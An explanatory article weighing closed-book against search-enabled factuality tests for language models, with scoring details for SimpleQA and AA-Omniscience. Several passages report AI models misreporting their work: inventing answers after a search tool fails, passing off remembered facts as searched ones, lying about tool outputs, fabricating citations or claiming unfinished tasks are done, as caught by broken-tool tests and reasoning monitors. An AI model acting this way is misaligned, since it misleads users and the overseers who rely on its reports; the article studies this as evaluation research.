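# Should factuality tests let AI models use their search tools?

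## What factuality tests measure and how they are scored

A factuality test measures how often a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, makes true statements about the world, makes false ones, or declines to answer. Developers publish results when they release a model, and outside groups run their own tests. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, without a search engine, files or other tools. In a tool-enabled test, it can use tools, above all web search, as it can in many of the products where people use it. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

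One of the 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, a set assembled at Google by Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), is about the day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. The answer key gives June 24, 1896. Suppose an evaluator puts this question to the same model twice. The first time, the model answers from memory and gives a date in 1901. The second time, it can search, so it finds an encyclopedia entry and gives the right date.

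The evaluator can conclude from the first answer that the model did not reliably learn this fact in training, and that it gave a date anyway instead of admitting it didn't know. The second answer shows that the model, a search engine and a web page together got the date right, but not what the model would have done if the search had come back empty. The first answer, however, is a poor guide to what someone using the model with search would have read. Scores with and without tools can differ greatly. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models without tools, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. They report that performance was nearly perfect with tools enabled.

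### Answering from memory and answering from search

A model acquires its facts during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the words that actually came next more likely. If many documents give the same birth date for a person, these adjustments make the model likely to predict that date.

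Researchers have traced these associations mainly to layers of the network called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares such a layer to a switchboard. One set of weights detects a feature, for instance that the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. A filter then blocks weak or accidental signals, and a second set of weights retrieves the associated facts. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues built fact-storing layers directly from a formula and showed that swapping one layer for another could edit the facts a network recalls.

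These layers can store only a limited number of facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that simplified versions of them can store a number of associations proportional to their number of parameters. This is consistent with evaluations, in which small models recall fewer facts than large ones.

Rare facts are a problem for models of any size. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why using a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model that assigns probabilities to sentences can do this by treating those above some probability as valid. They prove that a model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus two correction terms. One term is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model's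 probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often things are true. Pretraining encourages calibration.

Birthdays meet both conditions. Each has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern lets a model work out which is right. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document was accurate. The theorem covers only the pretrained model. Later training can teach it to abstain, but doesn't always. The model DeepSeek-V3, told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

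Search can help fill the gap. Before the conversation starts, the developer's software adds a description of the search tool to the model's input, including the format for requests. When asked a question, the model writes either an answer or a search request in that format, such as one for "Mohammed Racim date of birth". Software outside the model detects the request, pauses the writing, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input, usually as titles, addresses and extracts. The model then continues writing, and may open one of the pages, search again in different words, or answer.

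Each step can go wrong. The model may not search, or may search for the wrong thing. The page may be mistaken, or the model may misread an accurate one. The tool can also break. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests of GPT-5 in which staff disabled the tools on browsing tasks or made them return error codes. An older model, o3, gave deceptive responses in 61% of these cases, and gpt-5-thinking did so in 11%.

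### How graders mark short and long answers

The best-known closed-book test is SimpleQA, which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Annotators wrote its 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, so a question about a television character's partner had to name the season. The annotators kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the team dropped those on which the two disagreed. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and the team estimated from the results that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

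SimpleQA's annotators looked for questions that models get wrong, so a model that errs on 40% of the test's questions does not err on 40% of what people ask it.

Another language model compares each response with the answer key and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that names both men, even with a hedge. "I don't know" and advice to look it up both count as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

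Small changes to these rules affect scores. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned subset of SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues accepted numerical answers within a set range. For example, the answer key gives 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019. A response of 8,333 was graded incorrect until the key accepted anything from 8,199 to 8,365. They also told the grader to mark a response as not attempted if it lists several possible answers without choosing one, which turns some errors into abstentions. The cleaning also removed much repetition, since 119 of the original questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

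A long answer may contain dozens of claims, so scoring it takes an extra step. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on requests for biographies and detailed explanations, it had o3 list every relevant factual claim in a response. Further runs of o3, with a web browser, then checked the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The grader can browse the web even when the model being tested cannot.

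For long responses, the error rate depends heavily on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. If each response contains 20 claims, and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, about a third of responses will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). OpenAI reports both kinds of figure for different tests. Long-form grading is also less certain than short-form grading. When people checked a similar OpenAI grader on claims from realistic conversations, they agreed with it 75% of the time, although OpenAI's review of the disagreements suggested that the grader was finding real errors the people had missed.

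Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions on their own and as part of more complex requests. The answers differed systematically. For example, a model might give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked for it but get it wrong in an account of his life.

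### One set of grades, several scores

Scores are calculated from the graded responses, and the choice of denominator can decide which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers of the research by Kalai's team, reports results for two models on SimpleQA without web access. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%.

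Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the abstention rate is the percentage it declines to answer. Accuracy on attempted questions is the percentage correct among the questions it does answer. Net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It ranges from −100 to 100, and an abstention counts as zero. Wei and colleagues also use an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions.

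"Hallucination rate" has no agreed definition. OpenAI divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, divides it by the combined number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

| Measure | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 22% | 24% |
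| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | correct ÷ (correct + incorrect) | 46% | 24% |
| F-score | harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempts | 30% | 24% |
| Net score | % correct − % incorrect | −4 | −51 |
| Hallucination rate, all questions | incorrect ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Hallucination rate, questions not answered correctly | incorrect ÷ (all questions − correct) | 33% | 99% |

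o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher, but it does worse on every measure that takes account of wrong answers, usually by a wide margin. Both models have net scores below zero, which is what a program would score by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

The two hallucination rates rank this pair of models in the same order, but they can disagree on other pairs. Wei and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-mini got 63% of all questions wrong and o1-preview 48%, so o1-preview looks better on the all-questions rate. But o1-preview also answered far more questions correctly and seldom abstained on the rest. As a share of the questions not answered correctly, its errors come to 84%, against 69% for o1-mini, so it looks worse on the other rate. The all-questions rate estimates how often somebody asking these questions would receive a false answer. The other rate estimates how often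 the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer. A model can lower the first rate by learning more facts without becoming more likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

Among current models, the leader still depends on the measure. On the version of AA-Omniscience that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, at 54.

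### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Most leaderboards report accuracy, a practice that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A model with no information about someone's birthday scores zero if it abstains, but has about a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses a date. More generally, however uncertain the model is, some answer has a better than zero chance of being right, so abstaining never has the highest expected score under right-or-wrong grading, just as leaving a blank never does in an exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers.

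"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric that might score an abstention below a passable answer with factual errors. Adding web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because some searches fail and guessing can then still score better than abstaining.

When wrong answers are penalized, guessing raises a model's expected score only if the model is confident enough. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Net score sets *L* at 1, so the threshold is 50% confidence. A penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. The F-score discourages guessing less, because one more attempt raises the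 expected score whenever confidence exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30% therefore gains from any guess with a better than 15% chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how this affects a simple remedy. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the remedy cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the net score from 43 to 52. Models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic showed the same pattern to varying degrees, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

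They also reran the comparison between OpenAI's two small models. Given only the question, GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% and o4-mini 20.6%. When the models were also told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini barely changed, at 20.2%. Most of GPT-5-mini's new guesses were wrong, and its errors rose from 20.8% of questions to 76.7%. But it now scored higher than o4-mini, which suggests that o4-mini had been ahead because it guessed more, not because it had stored more facts. These experiments show what a score rewards, but not how much leaderboards influence the way developers train their models, which is harder to establish.

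### What a score is supposed to reflect

Educational testers discuss this problem in terms of validity. Much of their vocabulary comes from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, the American organisation that runs the GRE. In the 1989 chapter *Validity*, Messick treated validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score, so the same test can be valid for one purpose but not for another. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose current edition was published by three American professional associations in 2014, follow the same approach.

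A construct is the ability or tendency that a score is meant to reflect. For a test of fractions, the construct might be the ability to add and compare them, and the marks are only evidence of that ability. Construct-irrelevant variance is any difference in scores that comes from something else. If the questions are wordy, for example, a pupil who can do the arithmetic but is still learning English will lose marks because of the reading. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out an important part of what it is meant to measure. An example is a writing exam that has only multiple-choice grammar questions, so pupils don't have to write anything.

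If a test is meant to measure how many facts a model has stored, differences in how readily models guess distort the scores, and those differences are large. When the research group Epoch AI ran the Google questions without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, the group began telling models that the exercise was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Abstentions fell from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%. The change makes sense for a test of stored knowledge, but it would be a bad one for a test of whether a model can be trusted, because it removes the chance to see whether the model declines to answer when it lacks the facts.

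Search raises the same problem on a larger scale. If an evaluator wants to know what a model learned in training, a good search engine adds irrelevant variance to the scores, which can outweigh everything else that affects them. But a test without search leaves out much of what produces the answer, which matters to an evaluator who wants to know how often users read something false. Schools have had this argument over calculators. Testing specialists distinguish accommodations, which remove an irrelevant barrier, from modifications, which change what the test measures.

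Haas and colleagues use their questions only to test memory because models with tools score almost perfectly on them. A ChatGPT user could instead conclude from those scores that the closed-book score describes a system they never use, since OpenAI turns browsing on by default in ChatGPT. But OpenAI also reports that many requests from outside developers' software reach its models with no browsing tool attached, and for people using that software, the closed-book score describes the product they get. The two sides disagree about whether the test is of the model or of the product built around it.

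## The case for testing without tools

People who favour closed-book tests want a score that measures the model alone. When Haas and colleagues ran 13 models without tools, accuracy ranged from 10.2% to 55.3%. With search on, scores on these questions are close to perfect, so most of that range would have disappeared, and the remaining differences would have depended partly on each model's search engine. A developer testing whether a new training method helped would learn very little from a rise from 97% to 98%. A company that plans to connect a model to its own search tool also has a reason to want the closed-book score, because it won't be using the developer's search engine.

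A model's knowledge also affects how well it searches. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model must understand a question's context and acronyms to search for the right thing, and that a model which already knows the answer can save the time and expense of searching. The paper illustrates this with one chat, not an experiment, so it's unclear how much it matters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) adds that models need stored facts for fluency, for speed and for connecting information across contexts. For example, if someone asks for a two-page account of the causes of the First World War, at least some of the names and dates will probably come from the model's memory.

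Closed-book scores are also easier to reproduce. Web pages and search rankings change, so two evaluators who run the same tool-enabled test a month apart are testing slightly different systems. A search might also turn up the answers, since Haas and colleagues published their questions and answer key. Without tools, an evaluator needs only the same model, settings, prompt and grader to repeat a test. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each on AA-Omniscience, their 6,000-question closed-book test, and reported a standard deviation below 0.005 for each model's score. That figure is almost certainly on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes it less than half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100. It is too small to be on the published scale, where changing a single answer from an abstention to a correct one moves the score by 0.017.

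This stability depends on the questions staying out of training data. If a developer trains a model on the answer key, even by accident, the score goes up and nobody outside the company can easily tell why. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of their questions.

Closed-book tests also match the many requests that OpenAI's models receive from outside developers' software without a search tool. A developer might leave search out because it adds cost and delay, or because a law firm using the software doesn't want its clients' details sent to a search engine.

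### Stored, recalled or withheld

A model can fail a closed-book question because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but couldn't recall it. In either case, it can still avoid a false statement by abstaining. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missing facts, failed recall and abstention, but a developer needs to know what went wrong to improve the figure. More training text or a larger model might help with missing facts. If the model has stored facts it can't recall, the developer needs to change later training or let the model use more computation when it answers.

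Calderon and colleagues designed a test to separate storage from recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training text, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the last sentence of the passage with a question. The passages average 116 words and don't contain the answer. They reason that a model must have stored a fact if it can produce it in a setting so close to its training.

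The recall test consisted of four questions, asked without the passage. Two followed the order of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). Each model attempted every task eight times and passed a task if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it passed either of the passage tasks, and as knowing the fact if it passed all four recall questions.

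The researchers ran the recall questions with and without thinking, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer. This gave them five profiles:

| Profile | Encodes the fact | Knows it without thinking | Knows it with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
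| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

An analysis of more than 4 million graded answers from 13 models found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest, encoded 95–98% of the facts. But without thinking, the frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts, and even with thinking they failed to recall 11–12%. Recall failures made up over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and a larger share for stronger models.

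Small models do lack facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall did not improve as much, and recall failures made up more of the errors as the models grew, reaching 40% of facts without thinking and 33% with it.

Rare facts are the most revealing case, because researchers have usually explained errors on them by saying that models don't have room to store everything. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5 also recalled fewer encoded facts when the question was reversed, 74% compared with 82.9% in the original direction. Reversed questions were no harder when the models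 could choose from a list of answers, so the models could recognise answers that they had failed to produce.

Thinking helps most with rare facts and reversed questions. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3, and it cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded. Models with built-in thinking answered more consistently when they used it, which is evidence against the idea that thinking helps only by varying the answers so that one is more likely to be right. It is harder to rule out that models work out the answer from other facts, but these questions don't need several steps of reasoning, and thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that such models had encoded but couldn't directly recall, compared with only 5–20% of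 those they hadn't encoded.

Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model has two chances to show that it encoded a fact, but it must pass all four questions to show that it knows the fact. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would appear to encode 99% of facts and know only 66% of them, even though no task was harder than any other. The results for a single fact are far from independent, and the researchers found no significant effect of phrasing, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap. The comparison between rare and popular facts is more reliable, since the same definitions apply to both.

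The study also leaves out abstention. The researchers calculated grades only from right and wrong answers, and the models rarely gave any other kind. The results therefore separate stored facts from recalled ones, but they don't show which models would have abstained when they couldn't answer.

If these results carry over to SimpleQA Verified, the test mainly measures recall in the best models, though Haas and colleagues present it as a measure of stored knowledge. The results may not carry over, because Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and Haas and colleagues deliberately kept obscure ones. But evaluators should at least report whether thinking was on, because frontier models could recall 10–20% of the Wikipedia facts only with thinking.

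Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 closed-book questions based on web pages that scored poorly on a quality filter of the kind developers use to choose training text. They picked facts on which sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's birth date, which one page gives as August 26, 1910 and another as August 27. They kept a question only if authoritative public sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers, so these facts were not confined to obscure pages. The three strongest models produced at least one of the documented answers, with no incorrect ones, about 98% of the time. But even the best of them, Kimi K3, gave both answers only 52.4% of the time. An answer key that accepts only one of the documented answers would mark a model wrong for remembering the other.

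### What the model had a chance to learn

Another way to define a model's knowledge is by the contents of its training text. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, did this with Pythia, whose training text is public. They searched the text for documents that contained both a trivia question's keywords and its answer, and had a second model judge whether any of these documents was enough to answer the question. If none was, they searched again by similarity of meaning. They counted a question as answerable if at least one document passed. Human annotators agreed with the judging model 82.8% of the time.

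An earlier method treated a question as beyond a model's knowledge unless the model answered it correctly every time. Kusuma and colleagues found that 94.7% of the questions this method classified as unanswerable could be answered from Pythia's training text. In their own test set, 10,672 of 11,266 questions are answerable, also 94.7%. If the two figures cover the same questions, failing the earlier method's standard gave practically no information about whether the answer was in the training text.

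By this definition, the model should say "I don't know" only when its training text never contained the answer. With no extra training, Pythia rarely declined questions that went beyond its text, and it assigned nearly the same probabilities to its answers for answerable and unanswerable questions. Pythia is small by current standards and never had the later training that teaches commercial models to abstain, so the result doesn't transfer directly to them.

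The definition is also broad in what it counts as knowledge. A model may see a fact once in hundreds of billions of words and retain nothing of it, and it seems harsh to call its "I don't know" a mistake. Outsiders can't search the training text of commercial models, so they can rarely tell whether a model saw a given fact. In practice, evaluators have to compare a model's abstentions with its errors to judge whether it recognises its limits.

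### How AA-Omniscience tests abstention

AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics in six fields: law, health, business, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. A program built on GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes those that are ambiguous or too easy. One question requires the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The model gets no tools, and the prompt tells it that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. That instruction makes the test fairer than one that doesn't state whether abstaining is acceptable. The main result is the net score.

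When the test launched in November 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or about 49% of the whole test. Claude Opus 4.1 was three percentage points less accurate but answered only about 31% of all the questions wrongly, and it had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused to answer anything would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest that a smaller penalty for wrong answers might fix it. No model came close to refusing everything, although one abstained on 58% of the questions.

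Models that know more still aren't always better at recognizing what they don't know. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 report on the educational site DeepLearning.AI, notes that Claude Fable 5 came first on AA-Omniscience for both accuracy and net score but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. Such a model is a good choice for someone who asks a wide range of questions and checks the answers, but a model that knows less and abstains more might be safer for someone who won't check them.

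Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AA-Omniscience in its own safety reporting. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. The section on factual hallucinations reports that Mythos 5.1, tested on the public part of AA-Omniscience without web search or any other source of information, had a net score of 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. That was slightly below the earlier Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model. Anthropic released the successors to both versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026.

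The breakdown of answers is more informative than the net score. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The net score barely moved, so the extra correct and incorrect answers must have roughly cancelled out. Whether that makes it a better model depends on how much harm a mistake does. The extra answers are welcome in a pub quiz, but a doctor asking about drug doses would probably prefer the abstentions. The public part of the test also has only about 600 questions, so a score of 0.57 has a margin of error of up to about 0.07 either way.

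Anthropic has used closed-book tests for at least several models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factuality tests, all without search and all reported as net scores. On one of these, a set of difficult questions that people wrote for Anthropic's internal use, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and the older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41%. Anthropic does test search in the September card, but in the chapter on capabilities, alongside coding and mathematics. This suggests that the company sees making things up as a trait of the model, separate from its skill at finding information.

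### When the search tool breaks

Supporters of closed-book testing also argue, correctly, that tools fail and that a model should be safe when they do. But a closed-book test is a poor simulation of a tool failure, because nothing indicates to the model that it should search. When a tool breaks, the model sends a query and gets an error message or nothing. It should then tell the user that the search failed, because the user may assume it worked.

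A model with a search tool can mislead the user even when its answer is true. Suppose its search for Mohammed Racim's birth date fails, but it remembers the right date and presents it as something it has just looked up. A grader with an answer key would mark the answer correct, but the user would be misled about where it came from and would have too much confidence in the next answer.

OpenAI's broken-tool tests from 2025 were designed to catch this kind of deception. The same two models, or close relatives of them, also took the closed-book test of Haas and colleagues, so it's possible to compare the results:

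| Result | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, no tools | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| Abstentions on SimpleQA Verified, no tools | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools fail | 61% | 11% |

Accuracy would have predicted no difference. The abstention rates do point in the right direction, but a gap of less than five points would not have led anyone to expect one of fifty. GPT-5 seldom made up an answer after a failed search, but its result on AA-Omniscience would have suggested otherwise, because it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

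Anthropic's September card also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong closed-book answers than Mythos 5. But in Anthropic's automated audit, in which other models put Mythos 5.1 through thousands of simulated tasks, it was less likely than previous models to misrepresent the contents of files and tool outputs or to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't. Anthropic had already separated closed-book errors from this closely related kind of dishonesty about tools in its April card, which has one section for factual hallucinations and another for hallucinated inputs.

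There are only two comparisons, and the audit looked at much more than failed searches. Still, the results could plausibly diverge because a model has to detect that its own memory is unreliable to abstain in a closed-book test, and Pythia's probabilities show how weak that signal can be. When a search fails, the model can read the error message in the text. A developer can train a model to report error messages without making it better at judging its memory.

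Models therefore need a separate test of how they handle broken tools, and they differ enough to justify the trouble. When search was missing or returned errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, another of the company's 2026 models. Closed-book accuracy alone would give a buyer no reason to suspect a difference that large.

### Hard questions, and people who would search

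Critics of closed-book tests object that the questions are unfairly hard, and Haas and colleagues did make theirs harder on purpose. When choosing among similar questions, they favoured ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Finally, they dropped 73 questions because all the leading models could answer them, which alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 58.4 to 55.6. Jackson and colleagues also tested their questions on models from several companies to make sure they were difficult enough.

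The usual reply is that only a hard test can distinguish between good models, and that older tests stopped being useful once models could answer nearly every question in them. This is a good reason to use a hard test to rank models, but not to treat a model's error rate on the test as its error rate in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models may not hold for questions of different difficulty.

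The way evaluators select questions can distort even the ranking of models. If they keep the questions that certain models missed, those models and their relatives will tend to do worse. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost at least 4 points, while o4-mini gained 2.9. The models used to select the questions included GPT-4o and an older Claude model but not o4-mini. Other changes to the questions could have contributed, and the Gemini models' scores hardly changed even though a related model was also used in the selection. Evaluators can avoid the problem by selecting questions with models that won't be in the comparison, or by not selecting on difficulty at all.

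The other common objection is that most people would search, or would use a product that searches for them. Supporters of closed-book tests can accept this and still find the score useful, because a model with search doesn't always use it or get useful results. Suppose a model searches successfully on 95% of questions and gets 2% of those wrong, then answers the other 5% from memory and gets 40% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, and slightly more than half of its errors come from answering from memory, which is what a closed-book test measures.

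That calculation depends on a guess about how often searches fail. If they fail on 1% of questions instead of 5%, memory causes about a sixth of the errors, and a developer would do better to work on the search tool. The 40% is also a guess, because the questions on which searches fail may be harder than average or may concern events after the model's training ended. An evaluator can find out the actual figures only by watching the model search.

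## The case for testing with the tools users have

Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems, gave four models 1,329 questions about the news of 2025 and logged every search (*You.com vs built-in web search*, 2026). Each model answered without search and then with a tool from the search company You.com. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic also answered with their developers' own search tools.

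When the models could search, they did so for all but 126 of 13,290 answers, and every search returned something. Yet nearly a fifth of the answers were wrong. Even if all 126 answers given without a search were wrong, they would make up only about one in twenty of the errors. The rest came after a search, and a closed-book test can't examine what a model does with search results. Memory may have caused some of these errors, since a model can fall back on it when the results are useless. Models may also search less often when asked for an artist's birthday, which prompts a search less obviously than a question about the news.

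People who favour tool-enabled tests argue that tests should measure the product people use. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a tax deadline wants to know how often ChatGPT gets such questions wrong, not how often the model would get them wrong without search.

### Errors that only search can cause

One of Braintrust's questions required adding the service games the tennis player Carlos Alcaraz lost at the 2022 US Open to the sets he played in winning the 2025 title. With You.com, the model found 24 games in one passage and 22 sets in another, and correctly answered 46. With the developer's own search tool, it didn't find the 24, used the 22 twice and answered 44. In most disagreements between search tools, the tools likewise returned different numbers, dates or places, and the model calculated correctly from what it got.

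A search can also turn up a fact from the wrong year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), which announces an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, gives an example in its section on web answers. When asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason, the older model described Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, signed the winter before. OpenAI also admits that earlier answers could rely too heavily on search results, which led to long lists of loosely connected links.

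Citations add another kind of error. A model might give the correct birth date for Mohammed Racim but link it to a page about a different painter, so a reader who followed the link couldn't confirm the date. A closed-book test can't detect this, because the model has no pages to cite.

A test without tools also cannot detect a false report of what a search found. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes trials with real users in which automated monitors read the models' reasoning. The monitors flagged deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here includes lying about which tools the model ran or what they returned, and making up citations, but also overconfidence and other faults unrelated to search. When OpenAI broke the browsing tool on purpose, the two models were almost equally deceptive, at 9.1% and 9.4%.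 This laboratory test of one kind of tool failure therefore missed most of the improvement seen with real users.

Closed-book tests are least useful for questions about news. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 64% of Braintrust's questions about May 2025 but only 34% of those about December. With You.com's search tool, it scored between 80% and 87% in every month. The decline without search mostly reflects how much the model's training text contained about each month. SimpleQA avoids this problem by excluding questions whose answers change, but people still ask such questions.

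### How OpenAI tests the product

The system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, has the clearest example of a test designed around the product. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse, and had a grader with web access look for errors in the responses. It also ran SimpleQA without the web on the same models, so it's possible to set OpenAI's results side by side:

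| Model | Wrong answers on SimpleQA, no web | Wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts, browsing on | Responses with a major error, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

o3 comes second on SimpleQA and looks only slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking, but on ChatGPT prompts it has the most responses with a major error, more than four times as many as gpt-5-thinking. Someone choosing between the two for everyday use would have learned very little from the closed-book SimpleQA result.

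gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors while giving nearly as many correct claims, an average of 7.2 per response against 7.7 for o3, so its improvement didn't come just from saying less. Combined with the error rates, these averages imply roughly 0.3 wrong claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3. Since fewer than one in twenty of gpt-5-thinking's responses had a major error, most of its wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

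The columns differ in their prompts as well as their tools, so search may not explain the gap between them. In another comparison, OpenAI changed only the browsing. It gave the models requests for biographies and detailed explanations, and gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 both with browsing and without it. So the advantage that SimpleQA didn't show exists even without search. The GPT-5 card is therefore better evidence for testing models on the kinds of request people make than for turning search on, though supporters of tool-enabled tests often treat these as the same thing.

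OpenAI didn't use this method at first. For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, it published a short table of hallucination results from SimpleQA. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. A ChatGPT user couldn't tell from those figures whether the product had got worse.

In December, the GPT-5.2 card again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also singled out prompts in five areas where facts matter: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five.

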